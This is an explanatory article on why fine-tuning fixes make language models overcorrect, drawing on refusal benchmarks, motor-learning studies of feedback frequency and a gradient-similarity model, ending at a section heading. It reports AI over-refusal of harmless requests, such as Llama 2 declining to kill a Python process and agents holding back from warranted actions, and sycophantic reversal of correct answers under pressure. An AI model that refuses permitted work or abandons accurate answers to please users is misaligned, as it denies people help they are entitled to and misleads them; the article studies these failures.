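# Overcorrection from frequent, narrow feedback in fine-tuning language models

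## What overcorrection is and how it is measured

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn much of their behaviour in a late stage of training, when developers show them good replies or score the replies they produce. Developers also use this stage to fix faults. For example, they may train a model to refuse requests for weapon recipes, or to stand by its answers instead of telling users whatever they want to hear. Sometimes a fix unintentionally changes behaviour in cases where the old behaviour was right, which is called overcorrection.

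Over-refusal, the refusal of a harmless request, is the best-studied kind of overcorrection. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) records an example from Llama 2, a model that Meta released in 2023. Someone asked the model how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program, and it declined to help harm "any living being, including a Python process".

The other standard example, from *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026), starts with a correct answer. A model correctly says that Brendan Canty is a musician. The user asks "are you sure?" without giving any evidence, and the model changes its answer to poet. This unsupported reversal is a form of sycophancy, which means pleasing the user at the expense of accuracy, and developers want to fix it. In a companion example, a model wrongly credits a violin concerto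 to Tchaikovsky, the user supplies a reference note about Max Bruch, and the model changes its answer to Bruch. That update is warranted. If training against reversals made the model insist on Tchaikovsky even after seeing the note, the training would have overcorrected it.

### How a correction gets into a model

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one and appends it to the text. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers. Training changes these weights in small steps to make some continuations more likely and others less likely. Because the same weights produce the reply to every prompt, a change meant for one prompt also affects the replies to others, by an amount that nobody sets directly.

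Language models are first trained on a huge body of text. This produces a base model, which continues documents plausibly but makes a poor assistant. According to *Expanding on sycophancy*, OpenAI's May 2025 post-mortem of a faulty ChatGPT update, the company then uses supervised fine-tuning on ideal responses from humans or existing models, followed by reinforcement learning with reward signals from several sources.

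Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate a target reply token by token. For a prompt $x$ and a target reply with tokens $y_1, y_2, \ldots$, training lowers the quantity

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}),$$

which is small when the model gives each target token a high probability. A correction enters as a new target: the developer takes a prompt that went wrong and supplies the reply that the model should have given. Nothing in the formula marks the old reply as wrong. It loses probability only because the new one gains some.

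Preference training corrects a model with pairs of replies to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. Direct preference optimisation, a common version, raises the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the model's starting probabilities. Ma and colleagues built such pairs to teach models to keep a correct answer when a user merely objects.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts another model in between. People compare replies, and a reward model learns to predict their preferences and express them as a number. The language model then writes replies of its own, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The usual objective is to maximise

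$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $r$ is the score, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_0$ the model it started from. The KL term measures how far the output probabilities of the two have drifted apart, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. This KL penalty holds the model near its old behaviour, though only on the prompts that appear in training. A correction can enter RLHF through a person's comparison of two replies, through an extra term in the reward, or through the choice of prompts on which the model practises.

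### What "dense" feedback can mean

People who suspect that frequent correction does harm often speak of dense feedback. The word covers at least four things:

- The number of corrections, which may be fifty or fifty thousand.
- Their share of the training data. Five hundred refusals make up 5% of a set of 10,000 examples, and all of a set of 500.
- The grain of the score. RLHF commonly gives one number to a whole reply, but a developer can also score every step of a piece of reasoning, or every token. SFT is fine-grained by construction, since its formula has a term for each token.
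- How often the developer updates the model. Within a single training run the weights change after every small batch of examples. On the scale of releases, OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in roughly a year, and often combined many minor adjustments, each tested independently, into one of them.

A claim about density can hold in one of these senses and fail in another, so it needs to come with the sense attached.

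Feedback is narrow when it covers one behaviour or one kind of prompt, however much of it there is. It is one-sided when its examples all push the model in the same direction, whether it is narrow or broad. For example, a thousand training examples that all contain the word "kill" form a large but narrow set. If half are requests for help with murder, paired with refusals, and half are questions about computer processes or stage lighting, paired with helpful answers, the set is two-sided, because the harmless half contains similar prompts that the model should answer. A set of refusals that covers drugs, fraud, weapons and hate speech but includes no harmless requests is broad and one-sided.

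These properties tend to occur together. A developer in a hurry to fix a fault collects many examples of it, attaches the same remedy to all of them and trains on the whole set. If the model then overcorrects, the developer cannot tell from that case alone whether the cause was the number of examples, their narrowness or the lack of contrast examples.

### Measuring over-refusal

The best-known test, *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), has 250 safe prompts, 25 in each of ten types, that use the vocabulary of dangerous requests. Some use a word with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"). Others use a figure of speech, set the violence in a video game, ask for a definition, or concern a historical atrocity. *XSTest* also has 200 unsafe prompts as contrasts, written by making the smallest edit that turned a safe prompt unsafe, such as changing "kill a Python process" to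 "kill a person". These keep a model that answers everything from getting a perfect score.

Annotators read every reply and classified it as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal. A reply that warned against killing time at the airport and then suggested ways to pass it, for example, counted as a partial refusal. Searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry" instead gave GPT-4 a refusal rate of 13.2% on the safe prompts, compared with 8.4% by hand, partly because the search counted the model's condolences on a dead hamster as a refusal.

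In early tests, Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. It fully or partly refused all 25 questions about harmless contexts such as games and sport. GPT-4 complied with nearly all the safe prompts, and most of its refusals concerned the private details of fictional characters. A model from the French company Mistral refused almost none of the safe prompts, but it also complied with most of the unsafe ones. Some of Llama 2's full refusals came from its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation, rather than from its training. When Röttger and colleagues removed the system prompt, full refusals fell to 14% with no change to the model's weights.

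In August 2026, Jordan tested six production models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on prompts from ten public benchmarks, including XSTest, and found the classic over-refusal sets close to saturated (*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, 2026). As Röttger and colleagues point out, XSTest can expose specific weaknesses, but passing it does not necessarily show that a model is strong in general.

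For a wider view, Al Hasan and Biswas audited 21 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) in May 2026, on four benchmarks and more than seven million replies. Two of the audited models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B, also served as judges and labelled each reply a refusal, a safe compliance or an unsafe compliance. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that a model refuses; the harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful prompts to which it gives unsafe content. On OR-Bench, a set built largely from harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, over-refusal ran from 0.04% to 40.7%. Four of the models, with both of their rates on OR-Bench:

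| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all the models, the rates of over-refusal and harmful compliance were essentially uncorrelated (−0.03). Qwen did well on both and Airavata did badly on both, so a high rate of needless refusal is not simply a side effect of safety. But the harmful compliance rates are less reliable, because the judges agreed poorly about them (a correlation of 0.36) and almost perfectly about over-refusal (0.99). Comparing different models also doesn't show what happens within one model when its developer pushes refusals up, and there the two rates might well be correlated.

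The audit also found that Llama models stayed cautious and Qwen models permissive from one generation to the next. Al Hasan and Biswas attribute this more to the companies' fine-tuning than to model size or architecture. The pattern is suggestive but not statistically significant, because there were so few generations per family.

The audit covers no closed models, and several of the models it covers are old. Anthropic publishes over-refusal rates for its Claude models, measured on requests about sensitive subjects that deserve an answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives a rate of 0.09% without a system prompt, down from 0.35% for Opus 4.8. In September 2026 Anthropic reported 0% for Claude Fable 5.1, and 0.34% for the same model with the system prompt of its consumer app. These figures exclude the additional safeguards that Anthropic runs around the models.

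However, models handle single questions on familiar topics more easily than specialist subjects, decisions about actions or long conversations. *RefusalBench* (2026) put identical prompts about biological research to leading models, whose refusal rates ran from 0.6% to 94.9%; three of them refused more than half of the plainly legitimate prompts. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) tested models as agents deciding whether to carry out an action at work. The models held back in 28.1% of the cases where they should have acted, and acted in only 1.0% of the cases where they should have held back. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 fully or partly refused just 3.9% of safe single prompts, but its compliance averaged only a little over 60% in long dialogues where the scenario made each request harmless.

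Each of these rates describes a model at one point in time. Overcorrection is a change, so showing it requires measuring the same model before and after a fix. Published comparisons of successive releases come close to this. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cyber-related coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but also over-refused more. Overcorrection would look like this, but successive releases differ in many ways, and only a controlled experiment can show that the refusal training caused the extra refusals.

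### Measuring reversals

Tests for reversals add a second turn, in which the tester responds to the model's answer with either pressure alone or real evidence. Ma and colleagues measure how often pressure makes the model abandon a correct answer and, separately, how often evidence leads it to correct a wrong one. The separation matters because, as *FIGS* (2026) points out, an earlier benchmark called SycEval counted every change of correctness toward its overall sycophancy rate, which penalized models for accepting valid corrections.

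The wording of the challenge also affects how often models change their answers. The original experiment, *Are You Sure?* (2023), used several challenges, including one in which the user claims a doctorate in linguistics, and models changed 46% of their answers on average. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), models changed 4–11% of answers after a neutral "Are you sure?" and 15–34% after an explicit false claim.

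### Four views of the cause

The dispute is about why a fix affects more than the fault it was meant to correct, and in particular whether the frequency of the corrections is the cause. There are four proposed answers.

- Frequent feedback is itself harmful, much as the guidance hypothesis in research on human motor learning holds that constant feedback helps people during practice but weakens what they retain without it.
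- The examples are one-sided, so the model learns to refuse, or to stand firm, without learning where to stop.
- The reward favours the wrong behaviour, as when Sharma, Tong and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that human judges sometimes prefer a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one, and training then amplifies the error.
- The model treats a correction as evidence about what sort of character it is supposed to have, and behaves in keeping with that character in situations the correction never covered.

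## The view that frequent feedback itself harms learning

The idea that frequent correction is harmful in itself comes from experiments on how people learn movements. In a typical experiment, a learner tries dozens of times to slide a handle along a track in exactly half a second, or to putt a golf ball to a mark behind a screen. After some or all of the attempts, the experimenter tells the learner how far the result missed the goal, which researchers call knowledge of results. For most of the twentieth century, researchers assumed that more of it meant more learning. McKay (2020), in *An Evaluation of the Autonomy Support Predictions and Recommendations in OPTIMAL Theory*, quotes a 1961 review as saying that people improve with knowledge of results, don't improve without it, and get worse once it stops.

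In the 1984 review that introduced the guidance hypothesis, Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter disputed the assumption that more frequent feedback improves learning. They argued that feedback after every attempt guides people to the right movement so well that they come to rely on it, and that when it stops, they do worse than people who practised with less of it. Earlier researchers had mostly missed this because they measured learners only while they were still getting feedback.

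The argument depends on a distinction between learning and performance, which Schmidt and Bjork (1992) explain in *New Conceptualizations of Practice*. Scores during practice reflect lasting skill, but also temporary influences such as fatigue and boredom, which lower them, and encouragement and feedback, which raise them. Researchers therefore let the groups being compared rest, then give them the same retention test, usually without feedback. A difference between the groups counts as a difference in learning only if it appears on that test. Trainers outside the laboratory seldom see such a test, because their trainees have left by then. Trainees are also poor judges of their own progress; in a 1978 study of keyboard skills, people learned least from the practice schedules they liked best.

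### Experiments behind the hypothesis

One of the earliest of these results dates from 1962, when Lavery taught people simple movements under three conditions. One group heard its score after every attempt, another saw a summary of its scores after each set of twenty, and a third got both. In *Optimizing Feedback Utilization in Motor Skill Training*, a report for the US Army, Schmidt and Shapiro (1988) write that the summary group did worst in practice but best on later days, without feedback. The group that got both had all the information the summary group had, yet its performance fell as much as that of the group that got only immediate scores. So the immediate scores themselves seem to have done some harm.

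Schmidt, Young and colleagues (1989) repeated the experiment with summaries of 1, 5, 10 or 15 attempts. Longer summaries worsened scores during practice but improved them on a delayed test. Schmidt and Shapiro report an experiment with the same four lengths, in which 72 students each made 140 attempts to slide a handle along a track, reversing direction twice, in exactly 1,000 milliseconds. During practice, the average bias (the distance between a person's typical time and the goal) was 22 milliseconds for students who got feedback after every attempt, and 32, 48 and 52 milliseconds for those who got summaries of 5, 10 and 15 attempts.

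In a test without feedback ten minutes after practice, the groups did not differ significantly. Two days later the order had reversed, and students who had practised with feedback after every attempt were off by about 51 milliseconds, compared with about 26 for those given 15-attempt summaries. (The report attaches these two figures to the wrong groups, as its own description of the trend shows.) During this final test, the 15-attempt group improved, while the students who had received the most frequent feedback became less accurate.

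Summary feedback still covers every attempt, only later, whereas Winstein and Schmidt (1990) withheld half of the feedback. They used a faded schedule, in which people got feedback after every attempt at first and then less and less often. The faded group did about as well in practice as people who got feedback every time, and better on the retention tests. The gap was wider after two days than after ten minutes. In one experiment, Winstein and Schmidt also gave everyone feedback on every attempt of the test, which should have favoured the group that had practised that way, but the faded group still did better. Schmidt and Bjork use this result to argue against the simplest rival explanation, that people do best under the conditions they practised in.

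Winstein, Pohl and Lewthwaite (1994), in *Effects of physical guidance and knowledge of results on motor learning*, compared knowledge of results with a stronger kind of help, physical guidance to the target. They gave each kind either frequently or on a faded schedule. People who had frequent physical guidance did worst on a test of how well they remembered the movement. When the task changed slightly, both groups with frequent help were the least accurate. If feedback harms learning because people rely on it, the most supportive kind should do the most harm, as it did in the retention test.

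There is also some evidence from tasks other than learning movements. Schmidt and Bjork cite a 1990 experiment by Schooler and Anderson, in which people learning the programming language LISP did worse in practice with less frequent feedback but retained more. Programming is closer to a language model's work than sliding a handle is. However, in about a dozen older experiments on memorising pairs of words, reducing feedback made little difference to what people remembered shortly afterwards. Everyone in those experiments practised until they reached a fixed standard, and no one was tested after a delay, so the results are weak evidence either way.

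In most of these experiments, density means the share of attempts that receive feedback, and an experimenter cannot lower that share without changing something else. In two studies from 1978 and 1981, every learner got feedback ten times, and the experimenters lowered the share to 10% by adding ninety attempts without feedback. The 10% groups remembered the movement much better, but they had also practised ten times as much. Schmidt and Shapiro corrected this by giving two groups 102 attempts each, one with feedback every time and the other with feedback every third time. After two days, the second group's errors were slightly smaller, but the difference was far from statistically significant. They call this weak support for the hypothesis, yet their report's opening summary lists better retention from less frequent feedback as a finding.

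Faded schedules have a similar problem, since they change both how much feedback people get and when they get it. Chen, in *High Contextual Interference and Reduced Frequency of Knowledge of Results (KR)*, separated the two with a task in which people timed a response to a moving signal. Feedback on 30% of attempts, spread evenly through practice, gave the best results on later tests. So even if less feedback is better, fading may not be the best way to reduce it.

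### Why frequent feedback might do harm

The main explanation is that people come to depend on the feedback. A person who slides a handle can feel and hear the movement, and could learn to judge from that whether it was too slow, but has little reason to if a score arrives a few seconds later. Schmidt and Bjork suggest that frequent feedback blocks this processing, so people never learn to detect their own errors. They also suggest that the feedback becomes part of the task, so removing it disrupts performance. The students who drifted off target in the two-day test apparently did not notice, as one would expect if they had depended on the feedback.

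If frequent feedback harms people because they stop checking themselves, making them guess their own error before they hear the score should protect them. McKay cites a 2001 experiment by Guadagnoli and Kohl in which people who got frequent feedback learned more when they had to guess first. Schmidt and Shapiro had tried something similar with 64 students. Guessing made no difference during practice or ten minutes later, although they report some support for the idea overall.

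The other explanation is that people correct errors that need no correction. Nobody makes the same movement twice in exactly the same way. If someone aims perfectly and happens to be 30 milliseconds slow, the best response is to change nothing. But a learner who has just heard "30 milliseconds slow" will probably speed up, and the next attempt will then be too fast on average. Schmidt and Bjork mention that frequent feedback may make practice too variable for a stable memory of the movement to form.

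Some arithmetic shows how large this effect could be. It is an illustration, with simpler assumptions than any real learner would satisfy. Let $a_t$ be the distance between a person's aim and the target on attempt $t$, and let $e_t$ be random noise with mean zero and variance $s^2$, independent from one attempt to the next. The person sees the result $x_t$ and removes a fraction $k$ of the apparent error from the next aim:

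$$x_t = a_t + e_t, \qquad a_{t+1} = a_t - kx_t = (1-k)a_t - ke_t.$$

Suppose the aim starts exactly on target, so that every correction is a mistake. In the long run the variance of the aim, $V$, stops changing, which means that $V = (1-k)^2V + k^2s^2$ and therefore $V = ks^2/(2-k)$. The noise of the attempt itself comes on top:

$$\mathrm{Var}(x) = s^2 + \frac{ks^2}{2-k} = \frac{2s^2}{2-k}.$$

Someone who corrects the whole error every time ($k=1$) doubles the variance. Someone who corrects a fifth of it ($k=0.2$) adds only about 11%. Small corrections have a cost, though, because they also remove real errors slowly. If the aim is truly off, the fraction of that error left after $n$ corrections is $(1-k)^n$ on average:

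| Fraction corrected, $k$ | Long-run variance | Real error left after 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 $s^2$ | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1.33 $s^2$ | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 1.11 $s^2$ | 11% |
| 0.05 | 1.03 $s^2$ | 60% |

A beginner's errors are mostly real while an expert's are mostly noise, so it makes sense to correct heavily at first and lightly later, which is roughly the effect of faded feedback. Summaries help because noise largely cancels in an average. A person who waits for 15 scores and then corrects for their full mean ends up with a variance of only 1.07 $s^2$.

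Bandwidth feedback addresses the same problem directly, because the experimenter sets a tolerance and comments only when an error exceeds it. With a tolerance of $2s$ and normally distributed noise, a person whose aim is right would hear a correction about once in 22 attempts. When there is no comment, the learner can infer that the attempt was good enough. Marschall, Bund and Wiemeyer (2007), in *Does Frequent Augmented Feedback Really Degrade Learning?*, describe a golf-putting experiment by Goodwin and Meeuwsen (1995) that compared four such schedules over 100 putts. One group received feedback on every putt, and another only on putts that missed the target distance by more than 10%. The tolerance shrank from 20% to 5% for a third group and grew from zero to 20% for a fourth. The group that received feedback on every putt did best in practice, but the group with the fixed 10% tolerance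 did best on both later tests.

The arithmetic fits the data only partly. In Schmidt and Shapiro's summary experiment, the spread of each student's movement times during practice was 30.8 milliseconds with feedback after every attempt and 26.0 with 15-attempt summaries. If the summary group made no needless corrections, that difference would correspond to a $k$ of about 0.57, which is believable. But the differences in spread between the four groups were not significant, and two days later the groups differed mainly in bias, with little difference in spread. Needless correction could also produce a bias, because the aim stays wherever the last correction left it. However, that bias should have appeared as soon as the feedback stopped, and there was no sign of it after ten minutes. Dependence on feedback also doesn't easily explain the ten-minute result. Schmidt and Shapiro noticed this problem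 and suggested that summaries might protect people from forgetting instead of helping them learn more in the first place.

### Later tests of the hypothesis

Marschall, Bund and Wiemeyer pooled 40 studies that compared feedback on every attempt with less frequent feedback. They were testing for a reversal effect, in which less feedback makes practice worse and later retention better. On average, reduced feedback lowered accuracy in practice by 0.21 standard deviations and raised it by 0.22 on tests at least a day later. Researchers conventionally call an effect of 0.2 small. Adding two studies with no effect would bring the practice result below 0.2, and adding three would do the same for the delayed tests.

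Such studies almost certainly exist, because Marschall and colleagues had to exclude 44 others that did not report the necessary statistics. On the delayed tests, 15 of the 25 included studies supported the hypothesis, compared with 4 of the 23 excluded. Researchers often skip the details of results that are not significant, so an average pooled from complete reports will be too favourable. Marschall and colleagues also point to a 1989 paper by Wulf and Schmidt with 23 separate results. Six were significant and one fitted the reversal effect, and Wulf and Schmidt presented that one as support for their theory.

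The reversal effect appeared when people practised more than 90 times (an advantage of 0.55 standard deviations for reduced feedback on the delayed tests) and in artificial laboratory tasks (0.38), but there was no consistent pattern for sports skills. The effect was also clearer in the weaker studies than in the better ones. Marschall and colleagues draw the modest conclusion that instructors don't need to comment on every attempt, since leaving some comments out does no harm.

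*Meta-analysis of reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning and performance* (McKay, Hussien and colleagues, 2021) is a larger analysis, covering 61 papers with 75 effects and 2,228 people. Reduced feedback had no significant effect during practice, shortly afterwards or after a delay. The guidance hypothesis requires the effect to change between practice and the delayed test, but the change was not significant. Results varied a lot between studies, and none of the factors McKay and colleagues examined explained why.

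They also judged the experiments severely underpowered, meaning too small to detect a realistic effect reliably. The experiments averaged about 30 people per effect. With 15 people in each of two groups, an experiment would detect a true difference of 0.2 standard deviations only about 8% of the time. It would need nearly 400 people per group to detect it 80% of the time. When experiments are this small, most published significant results are exaggerated or due to chance, and failures to find an effect don't rule out a small one.

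*Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments*, a preregistered analysis, tested the timing claim. It found 74 eligible articles, but most had missing data. With values requested from the original researchers or read off published graphs, it could include 37 studies with 1,145 people. The advantage of reduced feedback was 0.06 standard deviations on immediate tests and 0.21 on delayed ones, and the difference between the two could easily be due to chance (p = 0.47).

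The delayed figure is almost the same as Marschall and colleagues' 0.22, but the two analyses draw on much of the same literature, so they do not confirm each other. A small benefit of less frequent feedback could well be real, but it could also be the result of publication bias. McKay's thesis shows how large this bias can be in related research on letting learners choose some feature of their practice, where the average benefit of choice fell from 0.43 standard deviations to 0.13 after correction for the selective publication of significant results.

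McKay also ran an experiment in which 72 people putted golf balls from behind a screen that hid where the ball went, so they could learn only from what the experimenter told them. Half got feedback on all 50 putts, and the others got it on half of their putts, on a faded schedule. The groups did not differ significantly on the next day's tests. Because the screen should have made dependence on feedback as strong as possible, this result counts against the hypothesis. But Marschall and colleagues found a clearer effect only above 90 attempts, well over the 50 used here, and 72 people are too few to settle the matter.

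Some experiments have found the opposite of what the guidance hypothesis predicts. In *Frequent feedback enhances complex motor skill learning*, Wulf, Shea and Matschiner (1998) taught 27 people slalom movements on a ski simulator. On the retention test, those who had received feedback all the time did best, followed by those who had received it half the time and then those who had received none. This may be because a ski simulator already demands all of a beginner's attention, and feedback makes the task manageable. A simple task may instead leave people with spare attention that harder practice can put to use.

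The result can also depend on which aspect of a movement is being learned. In *Reducing Knowledge of Results about Relative versus Absolute Timing*, Wulf, Lee and Schmidt (1994) gave separate feedback on a movement's rhythm and its total duration. People learned the rhythm better when they got feedback on it only half the time. Less feedback on duration brought no benefit, and people who had received it every time were more accurate when they had to produce a new duration. These findings limit the hypothesis, of which Schmidt was the main advocate.

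A 2002 experiment that McKay reports may be the most relevant evidence on whether the frequency or the content of feedback matters. People learned more from less frequent feedback when it directed their attention to their own body, but more from frequent feedback when it directed their attention to the effect of the movement. A 2010 study of children learning a soccer throw-in found the same pattern. McKay points out that both experiments gave feedback on how people moved, not on how far they missed, so they do not strictly test the original hypothesis. They do suggest that how often to correct someone depends on what the corrections are about.

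### From human learners to language models

Even if the guidance hypothesis is true of people, it may not apply to language models, but one feature of the human experiments does carry over. Developers normally deploy a model without the training signal, so every conversation with a user is in effect a retention test without feedback. The warning that practice scores can mislead also applies. A model may score well on the prompts and reward used in its training but do badly elsewhere, and only a separate test will show this.

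The dependence explanation applies much less well to language models. A person who expects a score can neglect the feel of a movement. A model has no bodily sense of error to neglect, and in ordinary fine-tuning it receives no score it could wait for. It produces a reply, or processes a target reply, and then the training program computes the error and changes the weights. The model's input contains no sign of whether a correction is coming. An exception would be training where the feedback is part of the text, such as conversations in which a reviewer's verdict appears after each draft. A model trained only on such conversations might do well with a reviewer and badly without one, which would be much more like human dependence.

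Fine-tuning also has no good counterpart to practising without feedback. People can learn from an attempt without being told the score because they judge it themselves, and according to the guidance hypothesis, too much feedback prevents them from doing so. In SFT, an example without a target doesn't change the model. Winstein and Schmidt reduced the frequency of feedback while keeping the number of attempts fixed, but a developer who halves it has used half as many examples, mixed them with other data, or given a long answer one score instead of many. Each of these changes can matter for its own reasons, and researchers can test them directly by making the signal sparser or fading it during training.

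The passage of time also affects people and models differently. Motor researchers wait at least a day before testing because, as McKay explains, memories of movements continue to stabilise for hours after practice, partly during sleep. Schmidt and Shapiro's groups did not differ after ten minutes but differed widely after two days. A model's weights don't change until somebody trains it again, so waiting alone cannot produce such a difference between models.

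Fine-tuning can, however, chase noise. The size of the step that training takes after each batch of examples, called the learning rate, plays much the same role as $k$. If the labels are noisy, some steps correct errors that don't exist. For example, two people may disagree about whether a cautious answer about medication was too cautious, and the model moves one way or the other depending on who labelled it. Developers already use the remedies from the arithmetic above. They average over a batch of examples before each step, which resembles summary feedback, and they usually shrink the steps towards the end of training.

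But noise of this kind would cause errors in both directions, with the model refusing some harmless requests and answering some harmful ones. An overcorrected model errs consistently in one direction, by refusing too much or changing its answers too rarely. The corrections themselves must be biased to produce such a shift.

Suppose the person reporting the score always adds a constant $b$, so a perfect attempt appears to be off by $b$. The learner now corrects $x_t + b$ instead of $x_t$, and the average aim moves until the reported error is zero, which happens when the aim is off by $-b$. This holds for every $k$ between 0 and 2. Smaller or less frequent corrections only delay the learner's arrival at this wrong aim. After $n$ corrections the aim has covered a fraction $1-(1-k)^n$ of the distance. With $k = 0.01$, that is 39% after 50 corrections and over 99% after 500.

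The damage in this illustration comes from the inaccuracy of the corrections, since 500 accurate ones would not have caused it. A developer could easily blame the number of corrections instead, because the side effect would grow as training went on and stopping early would reduce it. A real model is far more complicated than a single aim, but the illustration shows why an experimenter has to vary the amount of feedback and its content separately to find out which is responsible.

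Motor research has also found that varied practice can work better than narrow practice, which may be more useful here than its findings on feedback frequency. Schmidt and Bjork describe a 1978 experiment in which eight-year-olds threw beanbags. One group practised with a target three feet away, and the other with targets at two and four feet. On a final test at three feet, the second group was more accurate, although it had never practised at that distance. Schmidt and Bjork's explanation is that the children with two targets had to learn how a throw should change with distance, while those with one target did not. McKay found a related pattern in a preregistered experiment with 128 people who threw darts with their weaker hand. Those who practised on a single target did better during practice, but those who practised on several did better the next day on a target that was new to both groups.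 In the same thesis, the frequency of feedback made no detectable difference.

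## The view that one-sided examples cause the spillover

On this view, a model overcorrects because its training examples include only cases that call for the trained behaviour. Suppose a developer trains a model on a thousand dangerous requests, each paired with a refusal. The rule "refuse people who intend harm" fits these examples, but so does "refuse anything that mentions killing or stealing", and nothing in the data favours the better rule. The remedy is to add contrast examples, which are similar cases that call for the opposite behaviour. When training refusals, these are helpful answers to harmless questions like the one about the Python process, and when training resistance to pressure, they are cases where the model is right to change its answer.

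People who hold this view can agree that over-refusal grows as a developer adds refusals of harmful requests. They disagree with the guidance hypothesis about the effect of adding contrast examples. These are also corrections, so they make feedback more frequent, in the sense of more examples. Adding them should therefore increase over-refusal if frequent feedback is harmful in itself, but reduce it if the problem is one-sidedness.

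### How training on one prompt changes the reply to another

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, explain the spillover with a formula for how a training step on one prompt, $x$, affects the reply to another, $x'$. Let $z(x)$ be the raw scores that the model gives to every possible next token after $x$, before it turns them into probabilities. A step of supervised fine-tuning then works as follows:

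1. The training program compares the scores on $x$ with the target reply $y$. The result, $G(x,y)$, shows which scores should go up and which should go down.
2. The program works out how much each weight affects each score on $x$. This gives a large table of numbers, $\nabla_\theta z(x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights. It then changes the weights by $\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\nabla_\theta z(x)^\top G(x,y)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.
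3. The same weights also produce the scores on $x'$, so those scores change by about $\nabla_\theta z(x')\,\Delta\theta$.

Putting these together gives

$$\Delta z(x') \approx -\eta\, K(x',x)\, G(x,y), \qquad K(x',x) = \nabla_\theta z(x')\,\nabla_\theta z(x)^\top.$$

A further factor, $A(x')$, converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities:

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta\, A(x')\, K(x',x)\, G(x,y).$$

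The key term is $K$, the gradient similarity of the two prompts, $x$ and $x'$. If the same weights affect both prompts in the same way, $K$ is large and training on $x$ also changes the reply to $x'$. If different weights matter for each, $K$ is close to zero and the reply to $x'$ stays as it was. Lu and colleagues' rule of thumb is that training on $x$ with reply $y$ raises the probability of $y$ on $x'$ roughly in proportion to $K(x',x)$. They apply it only to the first token of the reply, since a reply that opens with an apology will usually go on to refuse.

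Lu and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning three base models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B (the last number is the size in billions of weights). The training set had 20,000 ordinary instructions with helpful replies and 1,000 harmful prompts with refusals. Afterwards, the two larger models replied safely to more than 90% of harmful test prompts, and the smallest to about 75%. But the models also refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. Refusal rates for both kinds of prompt rose together during training.

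Lu and colleagues also tracked the probability of refusal on three individual prompts. The probabilities for a question about eliminating jobs at a company and one about "terminating" people the user dislikes rose and fell together. For part of the training, the smallest model had about a 10% chance of refusing even to describe how a hurricane forms. The gradient similarity between harmful prompts and look-alikes was high and hardly changed during training, so fine-tuning was not teaching the models to tell the two apart. However, this measure uses only the size of $K$, not its sign, so a high value means that training on one prompt strongly affects the other, but doesn't by itself show in which direction.

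Refusals made up less than 5% of this training set, so spillover does not require a large share of refusals. The set also contained 20,000 helpful replies, but these answered everyday instructions, which seldom sound dangerous. The set was therefore one-sided near the boundary between requests to answer and requests to refuse, and on this view that imbalance causes the spillover.

### A worked example

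We can illustrate what the similarity rule implies with invented numbers. It is easiest to work in log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the probability of a refusal. A value of 0 means a 50% chance of refusal, and −4 means about 2%.

Suppose the log-odds of refusal start at −4 for both harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes. The developer makes 20 corrections, each of which adds 0.5 on harmful prompts. If the similarity between the two kinds of prompt is 0.6, each correction also adds 0.3 on look-alikes. Harmful prompts end at −4 + 10 = +6, so the model refuses nearly all of them. Look-alikes end at −4 + 6 = +2, so the model refuses 88% of them.

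The developer then adds ten contrast examples. Each lowers the look-alikes' refusal score by 0.5 and, because of the same similarity, lowers the harmful prompts' score by 0.3. Look-alikes fall to −3, or 5% refused, and harmful prompts fall to +3, or 95% refused. This corrects the over-refusal, but the share of harmful requests that the model answers rises from about 1 in 400 to 1 in 20.

With $n$ refusals and $m$ contrast examples, the gap between the two log-odds is

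$$0.5 \times (1 - 0.6) \times (n + m) = 0.2\,(n+m).$$

The gap between the two kinds of prompt depends on the total number of examples, whichever side they are on. The balance between $n$ and $m$ only determines where the two kinds sit relative to zero.

| Refusals | Contrast examples | Harmful prompts refused | Look-alikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 99.8% | 88% |
| 10 | 0 | 73% | 27% |
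| 3 | 0 | 8% | 4% |
| 20 | 10 | 95% | 5% |
| 30 | 20 | 99% | 1% |

A developer can reduce over-refusal to 4% by making fewer corrections, but the resulting model refuses almost nothing. More feedback on both sides gives better results for both over-refusal and correct refusals, except at a similarity of 1, where the gap stays at zero however many examples the developer adds.

The example simplifies real training, where the steps shrink as the model becomes confident of the target reply and some prompts are more alike than others. It also assumes that a contrast example helps every look-alike prompt equally, which is doubtful.

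### Where the contrast examples have to lie

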